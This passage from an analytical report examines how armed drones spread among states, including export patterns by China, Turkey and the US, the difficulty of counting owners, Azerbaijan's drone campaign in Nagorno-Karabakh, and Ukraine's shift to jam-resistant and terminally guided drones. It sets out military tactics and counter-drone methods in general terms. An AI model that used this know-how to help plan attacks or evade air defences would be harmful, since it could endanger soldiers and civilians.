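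However, the spread of armed drones cannot show how willing governments are to let a machine decide to attack, because a person still makes that decision. Some governments hesitated even over remotely controlled weapons. Drone Wars UK records that Germany agreed to buy armed drones only in 2022, after a long public debate about their ethics and legality. Italy had American approval to buy armed Reapers in 2015, but budget problems and political opposition delayed them until late 2023. Both countries could have adopted armed drones much sooner. They will probably object at least as strongly to a machine that picks its own targets.

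A software update can add autonomy to existing munitions, so autonomy could also spread faster than armed drones did. Quantity matters more for munitions, because a small state can rely on six TB2s as its air arm for years but may use up six loitering munitions in a morning. A forecast for munitions therefore has to account for who can keep supplying them.

### Which states wanted armed drones

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) asked whether drones went to the states that most wanted them or to those most able to get them. Their dataset, the first systematic one on the subject, covers unarmed as well as armed drones, so they could examine separately which states seek drones, which develop an armed programme and which obtain the most sophisticated aircraft.

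Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted whether a state would obtain the most sophisticated ones. This fits the competing theories, which suggest that threats make states want a weapon and capacity affects whether they can get it. But the finding about capacity applies only to the most sophisticated drones, so it is less useful for forecasting the behaviour of a state that would settle for something simpler.

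Fuhrmann and Horowitz also found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes, and suggested that each had its own incentives. For example, an elected government has reason to avoid troop casualties, while an autocrat may like a weapon that a few trusted operators can control.

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, looked at armed drones alone, over a longer period, 1994 to 2019. They separated pursuing an armed drone from obtaining one, and they let the effect of regime type vary over time. Security threats such as terrorism mattered again, but states that seek status were also more likely to pursue armed drones. Regime type had no significant effect from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and to obtain armed drones.

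The two studies seem to disagree about regimes, partly because they group them differently. If autocracies are keen to acquire armed drones and mixed regimes are not, a study that compares democracies with all other states averages those two groups together and may find no difference.

The result for the early period is also weaker than it sounds. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020), and all three are democracies. With only three owners, even a large effect of regime type on who obtained the weapon would be hard to detect statistically.

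### China opens the market

From 2011 to 2019, another 18 countries acquired armed drones. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to do so, according to the article, which Al Majalla reprinted. But the numbers were small, with an average of two countries, or about 1% of the world's states, acquiring them each year.

Horowitz and his co-authors attribute the spread of armed drones to a supply shock, a sudden change in who will sell a weapon, or at what price, that alters who can acquire it. The United States had the best armed drones and many interested buyers, but it sold few, mainly because it applied the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary agreement among suppliers to limit exports of missiles and large drones. China is not a member, and it said that the models it exported fell just below the regime's strictest category. It also placed fewer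 conditions on how buyers used them than the United States, whose policy from 2015 forbade buyers to use drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people.

Of the 18 new owners, 11 bought armed drones from China, and nine of those 11 were non-democracies in the year they first acquired them. The United States exported armed drones only to France in the same period.

A rival explanation is that many non-democracies happened to need drones just as China began selling them. Iraq was fighting Islamic State, Nigeria was fighting Boko Haram, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were at war in Yemen. Need must have contributed, and several of these governments might have bought from anyone. But the Emirates kept asking Washington for Reapers even after they had Chinese drones, which they did by 2015, so they did not start out preferring China. The State Department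 approved a sale in 2020, and the Biden administration then paused it. India, a democracy, sought armed American drones for many years and signed a contract only in October 2024.

One country's export policy can have this much effect because so few countries sell drones. The United States, Israel, China, Turkey and Iran made about 94% of recorded transfers of military drones, armed and unarmed, between 2001 and 2023. By comparison, the five largest arms exporters accounted for 70% of all major arms exports in 2021–25, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026).

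### Turkey takes it over

In 2021 Horowitz said the spread of armed drones was "inevitable because of Chinese exports". Penn Global's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*, which quotes him, reports that China had delivered 220 drones to 16 countries over the previous decade. He was right that armed drones would keep spreading, but the main supplier was already changing.

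China's drone sales were at their highest in 2014, and Turkey was the largest supplier by 2021, according to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024). The dataset records 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023, including leases and gifts. From 2018 onwards, Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65% of those sales, China 26% and the United States 8%. In 2022 six countries acquired military drones for the first time, and all six bought Turkey's TB2.

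CNAS attributes Turkey's success in selling drones to short delivery times and to good press from their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Niger signed for TB2s in November 2021 and had six by the following May. Croatia waited a year for its first, though Malaysia waited almost three years for a different Turkish model, the Anka. By comparison, Canada ordered American SkyGuardians in December 2023 and expects deliveries to begin in 2028. Denmark ordered SkyGuardians in July 2025 and expects them in 2028 or 2029.

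The price gap is wider still. Croatia paid about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or roughly $16 million per aircraft. Canada's contract for 11 SkyGuardians, with ground stations, support equipment and initial weapons, came to $1.8 billion, or about $164 million each. This tenfold difference shows how much less a government now needs to spend to own any armed drone, but it does not measure value for money, because the SkyGuardian is a much larger and more capable aircraft and the contracts cover different kinds of support.

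The change was largest in Africa, which received about two drone transfers a year from 1995 to 2019 and nearly 13 a year from January 2020 to September 2023. Many of the later transfers were of armed TB2s. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* describes African governments as rushing to add drones to their arsenals, but warns that drones have not always proved cheap or low-risk.

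Turkey's customers also look different from China's. They include elected governments in Poland, Romania and Croatia as well as the military rulers of Mali and Burkina Faso. The link between regime type and acquiring armed drones in 2011–2019 therefore probably depended on China's dominance as a seller, and may not have lasted beyond it. A forecaster who assumed in 2020 that the link would continue would have ranked the European buyers too low.

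By contrast, CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones after loosening its export rules. In July 2020, Washington reinterpreted the Missile Technology Control Regime to make slower drones such as the Reaper easier to export. Horowitz and his co-authors expected this to erode the advantage of non-democracies. But looser rules do not create a supply shock if the drones stay expensive, buyers face a long wait and the United States remains selective about whom it sells to.

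### Building a series of owners

No single source covers the whole period, so the table joins two. The figures up to 2019 come from Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann. The later ones come from Drone Wars UK, which counted 26 states in May 2022 and 48 in March 2025 (*Armed Drone Proliferation*). The last row is a count of the entries in its November 2026 list, including Kosovo.

| Date | States with armed drones | What the source counts | New owners per year since the previous row |
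|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2010 | 3 | States that had obtained armed drones | |
| End of 2019 | 21 | The same | 2.0 |
| May 2022 | 26 | States operating armed MALE drones | Not comparable |
| March 2025 | 48 | The same | 7.8 |
| November 2026 | 54 | The same | 3.6 |

The middle of the series, where different counts are joined, is the weakest point, because counting rules can change the total more than several years of proliferation. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2020), at Bard College in New York, could confirm armed drones in only 12 of the 95 states that had drones of any kind. That was a few months after the date for which Horowitz and his co-authors count 21 owners. CNAS (2017) had already counted more than thirty by including states that were still developing armed drones. Each total is defensible under its own rule, but plotting them on one graph would make the number of states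 with armed drones appear to rise, fall and rise again.

Even the Drone Wars UK list is slightly inconsistent about which states count as operators. It counts Belgium as one, although Belgium's entry describes only surveillance flights. Taiwan has received two aircraft of a closely related type but remains on the waiting list because the aircraft are thought to be unarmed.

A stricter coder would lower the 2026 total of 54. The coding rule requires good evidence that a state has working units of its own, and Jordan, Turkmenistan, Libya, Somalia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan lack it. Kazakhstan seems to have bought two Chinese drones in 2017 for prestige, and it is unclear whether Kyrgyzstan's drones are operational. Moving these six down to "owned" or lower leaves 48. Several other entries, including those for Kosovo, Kuwait and Tunisia, record little beyond deliveries. The number of states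 that have fielded armed drones with their own trained crews could be nearer 40 than 54.

The spread was fastest from 2022 to 2025, when roughly one in twenty of the states without armed drones acquired them each year. The rate has since halved. The keenest buyers may already have bought, or states may have shifted their spending to cheaper drones that the list leaves out. In either case, a forecaster who fits a curve to the totals would read the slowdown as saturation.

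Both bold and cautious forecasts about armed drones have proved partly wrong. In May 2014 a headline in the magazine Defense One predicted that "Every Country Will Have Armed Drones Within Ten Years". Ten months after that deadline, about a quarter of countries had them. In 2016 Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann wrote in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that almost a dozen states had armed drones, and that these would rarely win wars between states because air defences can shoot them down. They expected governments to keep using drones against terrorists and domestic opponents. Most of the strikes on the Drone Wars UK list were of that kind, but the number of states with armed drones has more than quadrupled since the paper was written.

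Contracts have predicted new owners better than general arguments have. In March 2025 Drone Wars UK named five states that had signed contracts for armed drones and the year it expected each to start operating them. Kuwait received its first in 2025, as expected. Croatia and Belgium, both due in 2026, already had aircraft in 2025. Angola, due in 2025, is still waiting, reportedly because it is short of money. India is due in 2029, but a diplomatic row with Washington has put its order in doubt. So three of the four deliveries due by now have happened. The November 2026 waiting list has eight states: Angola, Bosnia, Canada, Denmark, India, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand.

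Contracts will be less informative for autonomous weapons, since a published order for munitions seldom shows whether the software can choose targets.

### What sellers get in return

Drone exporters have different aims. Israel sells mainly for commercial reasons and had 39 buyers between 2001 and 2023. The United States sells mostly to allies, and nearly half of its drone transactions in those years were with NATO members. China and Turkey, and to a lesser extent Iran, use drone sales to build influence over buyers by also selling them other things that make it hard to switch suppliers.

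One method is to bundle drones with related equipment. In 83% of Turkey's drone sales, the buyer also bought Turkish electronic-warfare equipment at the same time or within the next three years. The equivalent figures were 51% for China and 43% for the United States. Turkey also sold anti-drone systems to all its drone customers. These figures don't prove that the drones led to the other sales, because governments that are already close tend to buy many things from each other.

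Joint production ties the buyer's industry to the seller's. Turkey, Iran and Israel each followed more than a third of their drone sales with a joint production or investment deal, compared with 15% for China and 2% for the United States. Kazakhstan signed a contract in May 2026 for a plant to build Turkish Anka drones, and Saudi Arabia has agreed to co-produce another Turkish model, the Akinci.

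Training is harder to measure. Press searches found a training agreement for 24% of Turkish sales and only about 2% of American and Israeli ones. These figures are surely too low, because sellers often include training in the sale and may not announce it separately. The Drone Wars UK entries mention Turkish training for crews from Kenya, Chad, Malaysia, Nigeria and Qatar, among others, and Belgian crews trained in the United States and Britain.

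A country that buys armed drones still depends on the seller after the sale. Only Turkish companies make the guided munitions that fit some Turkish drones, and buyers go back to them to maintain the optics and update the software. Turkish officials have said that exported drones carry location trackers and a switch that can disable the aircraft. The United States can cut off spare parts and ammunition, and France at one point needed US permission to deploy armed Reapers.

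This leverage is limited when the buyer can turn to another seller. Pakistan bought large numbers of Chinese drones and had to keep buying Chinese missiles for them, despite a high failure rate. It then turned to Turkey for TB2s and Akincis. But selling to one state can also prevent sales to its rival. The TB2's manufacturer says it will not sell to India because it sells to Pakistan, and Serbia cancelled plans to buy TB2s after Turkey delivered some to Kosovo.

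A state's ability to use an imported weapon may depend on a foreign government's continuing consent. This dependence could be greater with autonomous weapons, because a seller that controls the software updates could also decide which targets the weapon recognises or withhold the autonomous mode.

### How much capacity a buyer still needs

The Maldivian president announced in March 2024 that the country's TB2 armed drones were patrolling the sea. India has no armed drones, having worked on its own for more than a decade before abandoning the project in January 2024. Indonesia spent at least seven years on a home-built model, cancelled it in 2022, and now flies Chinese and Turkish ones. The industrial limits that Gilli and Gilli describe evidently still apply to states that try to build this kind of drone, but a state can avoid them by buying one.

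Buying drones also lowers the organisational demands. The Gillis described a Reaper as needing a large ground staff, which would have ruled out most of today's owners. The TB2 needs a much smaller one, and the seller supplies instructors, maintenance and sometimes the crews. It therefore makes sense to score the package on offer rather than the most advanced version of the technology. A forecast based on the Reaper would have predicted slow diffusion, while one based on the TB2 with training and support would have placed it close to the technologies that adoption-capacity theory treats as cheap and undisruptive.

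That defence of the theory may be circular, because someone looking back from 2026 can easily call the TB2 undemanding just because so many states adopted it. A forecaster could have scored how demanding it was in 2018, using its price, the length of its training course and the size of its crew, but apparently nobody did.

A seller can teach a buyer to fly armed drones and release bombs in a few months, but the buyer has to develop its own ability to identify who is on the ground, which requires informants, analysts and officers willing to call off an attack. Niger's six TB2s arrived in May 2022 while the country was still training pilots and image analysts and building a base for them. In January 2026 one of its drone strikes, apparently aimed at insurgents, hit a crowded market and killed 17 civilians. Nigeria had used armed drones regularly since 2017, yet in December 2023 one of its strikes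 killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival.

States must also be able to maintain their drones. *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, quotes Fuhrmann's view that countries such as Iraq were unlikely to field Reaper-like drones successfully in the near future. Iraq has had trouble keeping even its simpler Chinese drones in the air, which suggests that he was broadly right.

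A state's capacity predicts little about whether it will own an armed drone once a willing seller offers a cheap one with training. Money, access to a seller and a reason to buy matter more. Capacity still helps predict which states will keep their drones working for years, use them accurately and cope if the seller withdraws. It may also matter more against enemies with good air defences, which most of these buyers have not yet fought.

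### The drones outside the count

All these totals exclude one-way attack drones, which are closer to the autonomous weapons being forecast. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter of its 2026 Yearbook, reports that better guidance, engines and payloads are making these drones more like short-range missiles. States are producing and exporting many kinds of missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before, and moving towards more autonomous models that use AI.

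One-way drones have had a different history from the TB2. CNAS dates loitering munitions to the late 1980s but finds significant international interest only after Azerbaijan used them successfully in 2020. Their suppliers also differ. Poland, which imports its larger armed drones, has sent many of its own Warmate munitions to Ukraine. Iran, a minor seller of reusable drones, has supplied one-way models to Russia and Tajikistan, and to Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The last three are not states, so a list of states with armed drones would omit them even if it counted one-way models.

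Unarmed drones are missing too, although the Center for the Study of the Drone describes six ways they commonly help other weapons strike.

Ukraine shows how misleading the omission can be. It qualifies for the Drone Wars UK list because of its TB2s, which observers have hardly seen since August 2022. It would not qualify if it owned only the small drones it used on 1 June 2025. That day it attacked several Russian airbases with more than 100 of them, which it had smuggled into Russia, and reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, according to SIPRI.

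## Reading the evidence from Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

Wars reveal some of what lists of drone owners miss, including which units can use a weapon against an enemy who is trying to stop them. Foreign governments watch wars closely. Wars also produce a great deal of propaganda, and three questions help a forecaster pick out the evidence that bears on diffusion.

- What did adoption require? The answer lies in prices, training times, new units and changes in who may order an attack.
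- Who supplied what the adopter lacked? An ally may have provided crews, parts or jammers that the next buyer would have to find elsewhere.
- Did other states then change their plans? Orders, cancellations and new countermeasures count if they came after the war and the state was not already heading that way.

Whether the weapon won the war is a separate matter. Governments buy what they believe worked, and they can be wrong.

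### How Azerbaijan used its drones

Other states recognise the mountainous region of Nagorno-Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan, but Armenians had controlled it since a war in the early 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and won in 44 days. Gas exports had paid for its long military build-up. The two countries spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion a year and Armenia $638 million, according to *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022).

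Most of Azerbaijan's drones were Israeli. Calcara's team lists about 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all loitering munitions, along with some surveillance aircraft. Azerbaijan had far fewer TB2s. *Bayraktars Over Artsakh* (Nazaretyan, 2021) collects estimates that range from six to "ten or more".

Azerbaijan attacked Armenia's air defences in stages. It fitted old An-2 biplanes with remote controls and flew them towards Armenian lines. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, the signals revealed the radars' positions, and Azerbaijan struck them with loitering munitions and radar-homing missiles. Turkish equipment jammed radars that still worked. TB2 drones could then circle over Armenian guns and convoys with little risk of being shot down.

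Some of those strikes may count as combat use of an autonomous weapon. The Harop can home on radar signals as the Harpy does, or an operator can steer it by video. Footage of a strike suggests that an operator was watching, but the Harop could have dived onto a transmitting radar without one. A coder who doesn't know which mode was used should record combat use of a loitering munition and leave the autonomous level blank.

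### Counting the losses

Oryx (2020), a blog that logs military losses from photographs and video, documented 1,676 lost pieces of Armenian equipment, of which Azerbaijan had destroyed 844 and captured 796. Drones can't capture equipment, so nearly half the list is evidence of what ground troops did or what Armenian crews left behind.

For many of the destroyed items, Oryx names the weapon responsible. The totals below are my count of the entries for four kinds of target, and they differ by a few from the blog's own subtotals.

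| Armenian equipment destroyed | TB2 | Loitering munition | Spike anti-tank missile | No weapon named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 85 | 13 | 23 | 23 |
| Towed guns | 131 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Rocket launchers | 61 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Surface-to-air missile systems | 19 | 11 | 0 | 3 |

The table gives the TB2 an overwhelming share of the kills, probably larger than its true share. There is no column for artillery because Oryx credits artillery with only one of these kills, a tank shared with a TB2, although both armies fired guns and rockets throughout the war. A TB2 films whatever it hits, and Azerbaijan's defence ministry published the footage, whereas a howitzer records nothing. Hecht (2022) adds in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* that in some videos the TB2 may only have been watching while another weapon struck.

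The bottom row matters more for forecasting autonomous weapons. The air defences that TB2s destroyed there were all older short-range systems. S-300 launchers and Tors were the most capable defences on the list, and in every case where Oryx names the weapon that destroyed one, it was a loitering munition.

Hecht counts 563 certain kills by drones, about 13 a day. Scaling this up to match the Azerbaijani president's claims gives 22 a day, which is steady attrition rather than a massacre. Drones hit nearly twice as many artillery pieces as armoured vehicles, and most strikes hit guns, reserves and supplies behind the front. At least 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers still died, compared with almost 4,000 Armenian dead and missing.

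Official figures are much less reliable. Azerbaijan claimed 61 air-defence kills by 7 October, cut the total to 27 two days later, and claimed 73 by the end of the war. Calcara and colleagues report around sixty for the opening phase, close to the number that Azerbaijan had withdrawn. The National's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war* quotes a former Armenian-side commander as saying that half of the anti-aircraft assets were gone on the first morning and that Armenia lost four of its six Tors, but Oryx could confirm only two of those Tor losses.

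### What Armenia lacked and what Turkey supplied

Most of Armenia's air defences were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s. TB2 drones flew too high for many of them to reach, according to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, and the longer-ranged systems were designed to detect larger, faster aircraft. Units could not share data well, so a battery that detected a drone might be unable to pass its location to another that could hit it. Hecht considers the Tor the only real threat to these drones, and six Tors could not cover a mountainous region.

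Armenia misread the warning it had received about loitering munitions. Azerbaijan had used them in skirmishes since 2016, and after four days of fighting in July 2020, an Armenian general boasted that his army had destroyed more than a dozen. The Armenian government had meanwhile bought Su-30 fighters, which took no part in the war that followed. Hecht suggests that Azerbaijan may have used its munitions sparingly in July, which would have made Armenia's defences look better than they were.

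Azerbaijan adopted the TB2 very quickly. Its defence minister announced the plan to buy armed Turkish drones on 22 June, 14 weeks before the war began (bne IntelliNews, *Defence minister says Azerbaijan to acquire armed drones from Turkey*). Qatar's pilots trained for four months before they could fly the same aircraft, so it would be surprising if Azerbaijani crews had managed without help. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing intelligence sources, reported that about 20 Turkish drone operators were at an Azerbaijani airfield that summer. Rob Lee, an independent analyst, also thinks Turkish crews flew the TB2s. Moscow had its own reasons to stress Turkey's role, but the short timeline makes Turkish involvement plausible.

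Turkey also provided electronic-warfare units, experience from Syria and Libya, and, by some accounts, commanders who oversaw the drone campaign. Azerbaijan had certainly fielded loitering munitions by the autumn of 2020, but it may have owned TB2s without being able to field them on its own. The war is therefore not proof that a state can absorb an armed drone in one summer, because Azerbaijan drew on Turkey's organisational capital.

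### The dispute over a drone revolution

European Security & Defence (2021) called the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict "the first modern war primarily decided by unmanned weapons". Ben Wallace, then Britain's defence secretary, credited TB2s with destroying hundreds of armoured vehicles, as quoted in Times Aerospace's *Azerbaijan exercises with Turkish drones*.

Calcara and colleagues reject three claims behind the idea of a drone revolution: that drones favour the attacker by slipping past air defences, that they help the weak against the strong, and that they make close combat unnecessary. In Nagorno-Karabakh the drones got through because the defences were poor, and they became less effective once better Russian jammers and missiles arrived. Azerbaijan, the richer country, won. Ground troops also did much of the fighting, most clearly at Shusha, the town whose fall ended the war. About 400 Azerbaijani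 special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach it, then fought in the streets while fog kept the drones away.

Oryx's *A Monument of Victory* (2021) argues that Armenian weakness alone does not explain the TB2's success, because the drone had also destroyed air defences in Syria and Libya. Calcara's team cites the same two wars for the opposite conclusion, since defenders there shot many drones down. Both can be right, because Oryx emphasises what the TB2 destroyed and Calcara's team emphasises how often it was lost. For a buyer, whether the results justify the losses depends on price. Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* puts a TB2 at around $5 million and an American Reaper at about $20 million, so a government can risk a TB2 where it would hesitate to send a Reaper.

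The claim about weak states is harder to settle with this case. Armenia, the weaker side, had hardly any armed drones, so we cannot tell from the war how much they would have helped. Hecht thinks the tactical effects were nothing new and that an air force like Israel's would have done at least as well with manned aircraft. But he expects a strategic revolution, because drones give some air power to states and groups that could never afford a capable air force. The criticism from Calcara's team does not refute this argument, which is the one that matters for diffusion.

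Analysts also disagree about how much it costs to defend against drones. CSIS and Calcara's team blame Armenian troops for bunching together in the open, which training could correct fairly cheaply. Hecht replies that much of the terrain offered no cover, that cameras found vehicles under nets anyway, and that an army in hiding cannot counter-attack. If he is right, every ground force needs mobile weapons that shoot down drones, which would cost much more than training.

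The evidence suggests that Azerbaijan needed both drones and infantry to win as it did. The drones' role impressed other governments, even though it fell short of a revolution in warfare.

### Who bought afterwards

Azerbaijan was itself reacting to the TB2's success in Syria and Libya, which came just before its minister announced the purchase. The demonstration point for the TB2 was therefore three wars in 2020, of which Nagorno-Karabakh was the most widely seen.

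Before that year the TB2 had few known foreign customers, chiefly Qatar and Ukraine. Poland ordered 24 in May 2021. Morocco acquired TB2s in 2021, mainly to fight insurgents in Western Sahara, and its rival Algeria responded by ordering Turkish and Chinese drones. Tunisia bought the Turkish Anka-S the same year. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which already had Chinese models, made large purchases of Turkish drones in 2022 and 2023. Crisis Group found that at least 26 states had Turkish drones by the end of 2023.

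The timing supports a demonstration effect, because Turkey had been willing to sell the TB2 before 2020 and few governments had asked. But Crisis Group's interviews point to other reasons to buy, including low prices, shared know-how and company trainers who stay for a year or more, so a forecaster can't assign each sale to one cause. Algeria's orders fit the threat theory best, since a neighbour's purchase triggered them.

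Armenia has since ordered Indian air-defence missiles, a response that a count of new drone owners would miss.

### Ukraine and the last part of an attack

Ukraine's TB2 drones struck Russian columns in the first weeks of the invasion of February 2022, and the videos impressed buyers around the world. Russian air defences then recovered. When Ukraine asked for the American Gray Eagle, a larger but similar drone, one of its pilots said in an interview quoted by Lawfare that it had "a 90% chance" of being shot down.

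Ukrainian and Russian units turned to first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that cost a few hundred dollars each and that a pilot in video goggles flies into the target. Their weakness is the radio link. When a jammer fills the frequency with noise, the pilot's picture breaks up and the drone crashes or flies on blindly. The link is often worst in the final seconds, when the drone drops behind trees or hills and nears jammers mounted on the vehicle it is attacking. CNAS (2024) judged electronic warfare the most effective way to stop drones in Ukraine.

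One way to counter jamming is to control the drone through a thin optical cable that unwinds behind it, which no jammer can affect. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both do this on a large scale. The cable lets a person stay in control until impact, but it limits range and can snag. The other way is terminal guidance, in which the pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then follows the target's image and steers the drone to it, even if the link fails.

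Terminal guidance spread within about two years. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that neither side was using AI drones at scale in June 2025. It described narrow tasks, such as target locking and navigation without satellite signals, as easier to automate. The newsletter Trench Art later described terminal guidance as widely adopted in Ukraine. By January 2026, drones on both sides were sometimes completing the final seconds of an attack alone, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026).

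Terminal guidance does not make a drone an autonomous weapon under any of the main definitions, because a person has picked the particular target. But a drone that flies to an area and looks for any vehicle of a certain class is a lethal autonomous weapon under paragraph 25 of the CCW group's report, even though adding this ability may take only a modest extension of the army's existing software.

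The raid on Russian airbases in June 2025 falls near that line. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, Ukraine said the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal. The chair's reading of paragraph 25 would probably exclude the attack if planners had chosen the particular group of parked bombers beforehand, but would probably include it if they had only told the software what a bomber looks like.

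Russia may already have fielded autonomous weapons. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be in use there within a few years. Both accounts can be true if Russia has used such weapons only occasionally. The Ukrainian news agency UNN also reported that month, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

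### The figures and who produced them

Production figures come mostly from governments with a reason to impress. Ukraine's target for 2026 is 10 million drones of all kinds, or more than 27,000 a day, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Ukrayna umudunu dronlara bağladı* (2026). Fried's essay for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that puts actual use at about 10,000 a day. In April 2025, President Vladimir Putin gave a figure for Russia of 1.5 million drones in a year, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Russian output has very likely grown since.

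Reports can disagree about what the same figure measures. In August 2026 Zelenskyy set a goal of 1,000 long-range drones a day, up from 300. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, describes both figures as drones used in strikes on Russia. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) presents 300 as daily production. Production and use can differ widely, because an army may build 300 drones a day but launch none for a week while it saves them for a large raid.

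The share of drones with autonomous functions is harder to establish. The researcher Kateryna Bondar reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, roughly half a per cent of its drone purchases. Adoption since then has been described as "widespread", which could mean a tenth of all drones or most of them. The description usually refers to terminal guidance, so the share that can choose a target is certainly much smaller.

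Success rates are the most useful figures, but they are also the hardest to compare. Researchers from RUSI who interviewed Ukrainian units estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a foreign volunteer, recorded hits on 43% of his team's flights, or 20 to 30% if he included missions the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming. Bondar gave a success rate of 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous guidance and 10 to 20% for those without it. Her figures draw on people who build or use the systems. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* had earlier reported 80% as a hope. Litnarovych's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* reports that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes a guidance module, also says its module vastly improves success under jamming. A fair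 test would have one unit alternate between drones with and without autonomous guidance on the same stretch of front.

Adoption makes sense even if these claims are greatly exaggerated. Suppose a piloted drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. If guidance software adds $100 to the price and raises the hit rate to 75%, each hit costs $800. Raising the hit rate to just over 18% would be enough to justify buying the software, and an army short of skilled pilots would benefit beyond these savings.

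### How Ukraine and Russia reorganised

In 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military, with its own commander. Officers who specialise in drones no longer depend on artillery or infantry officers for promotion. The branch develops methods and runs the best drone units, but most brigades also keep their own.

The links between units and makers probably matter more. Ukrainian brigades can buy some equipment directly, and engineers talk to the pilots who use it. Under a government scheme, units upload video of their hits, receive points once officials confirm them, and spend the points on drones in an online shop. This moves money quickly to successful units and products that work, but units also learn to chase targets that earn more points and are easier to capture on video.

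Foreign companies have also helped Ukraine. Palantir, an American data-analysis firm, keeps a small team in Kyiv that adapts its software for use at the front, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded the company behind the Bumblebee, one of the more advanced semi-autonomous drones. In May 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that partners train their models on data from a real war and Ukraine gets autonomous systems sooner in return. Ukraine thus exchanged experience the companies lacked for the computing skill and capital it needed. This is close to what Ding and Dafoe would predict, except that part of the civilian industry is abroad.

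These arrangements are meant to speed up changes to drones. When Russia jams a new frequency or changes its camouflage, a drone that worked last month may stop working, and its maker has to revise it within weeks.

Russia began with a more centralised system, which was slower to pick up new ideas but better at producing one design in quantity. In 2024 it set up a centre called Rubicon that tests drones, trains crews and sends its own teams to the front to hunt Ukrainian drone pilots. By late 2025 it had also created an unmanned branch. Russian developers now have engineering help from AI as well. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that found Russian operators handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents.

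Adoption-capacity theory explains Ukraine well, because the 2014 revolution gave it a young military organisation by Horowitz's measure. The theory has more difficulty with Russia, whose older and more rigid organisation took perhaps only a year or two longer to make similar changes. Fear of losing seems to have made up for much of the difference in flexibility. Ukraine had both a flexible organisation and a fear of losing, so its case can't show how much each contributed.

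### What a peacetime military could copy

| Wartime practice | Peacetime version | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A separate drone branch | A new branch with its own promotions | Combat results to win budget arguments with older branches |
| Direct purchases by units | A budget and catalogue for each brigade | Tolerance of waste and failed products |
| Points for confirmed hits | Scores in exercises | An enemy who hides and shoots back |
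| Software that learns from combat video | Data from Ukraine or another ally | Data on the military's own likely enemy and terrain |
| Revision every few weeks | Engineers attached to a test unit | A live opponent, and freedom to jam radio near towns and airports |

The top row is the easiest to copy but the weakest evidence, because a headquarters can exist for years before any unit fights differently. The American plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command resembles this row. The bottom row is the hardest to copy, because no government can arrange to have an inventive enemy. If a peacetime army buys 10,000 munitions and stores them, their software will also become outdated. The army would do better to buy fewer and pay for updates. A coder should look for update contracts when deciding whether a state has really fielded the weapon.

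People can carry some of this knowledge abroad. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe how people in conflict zones learn skills, such as evading countermeasures, that open sources don't teach. They cite reports that members of drug cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, though they note that cartel drone attacks were already rising. They think human skill has spread this way so far, but not knowledge of AI.

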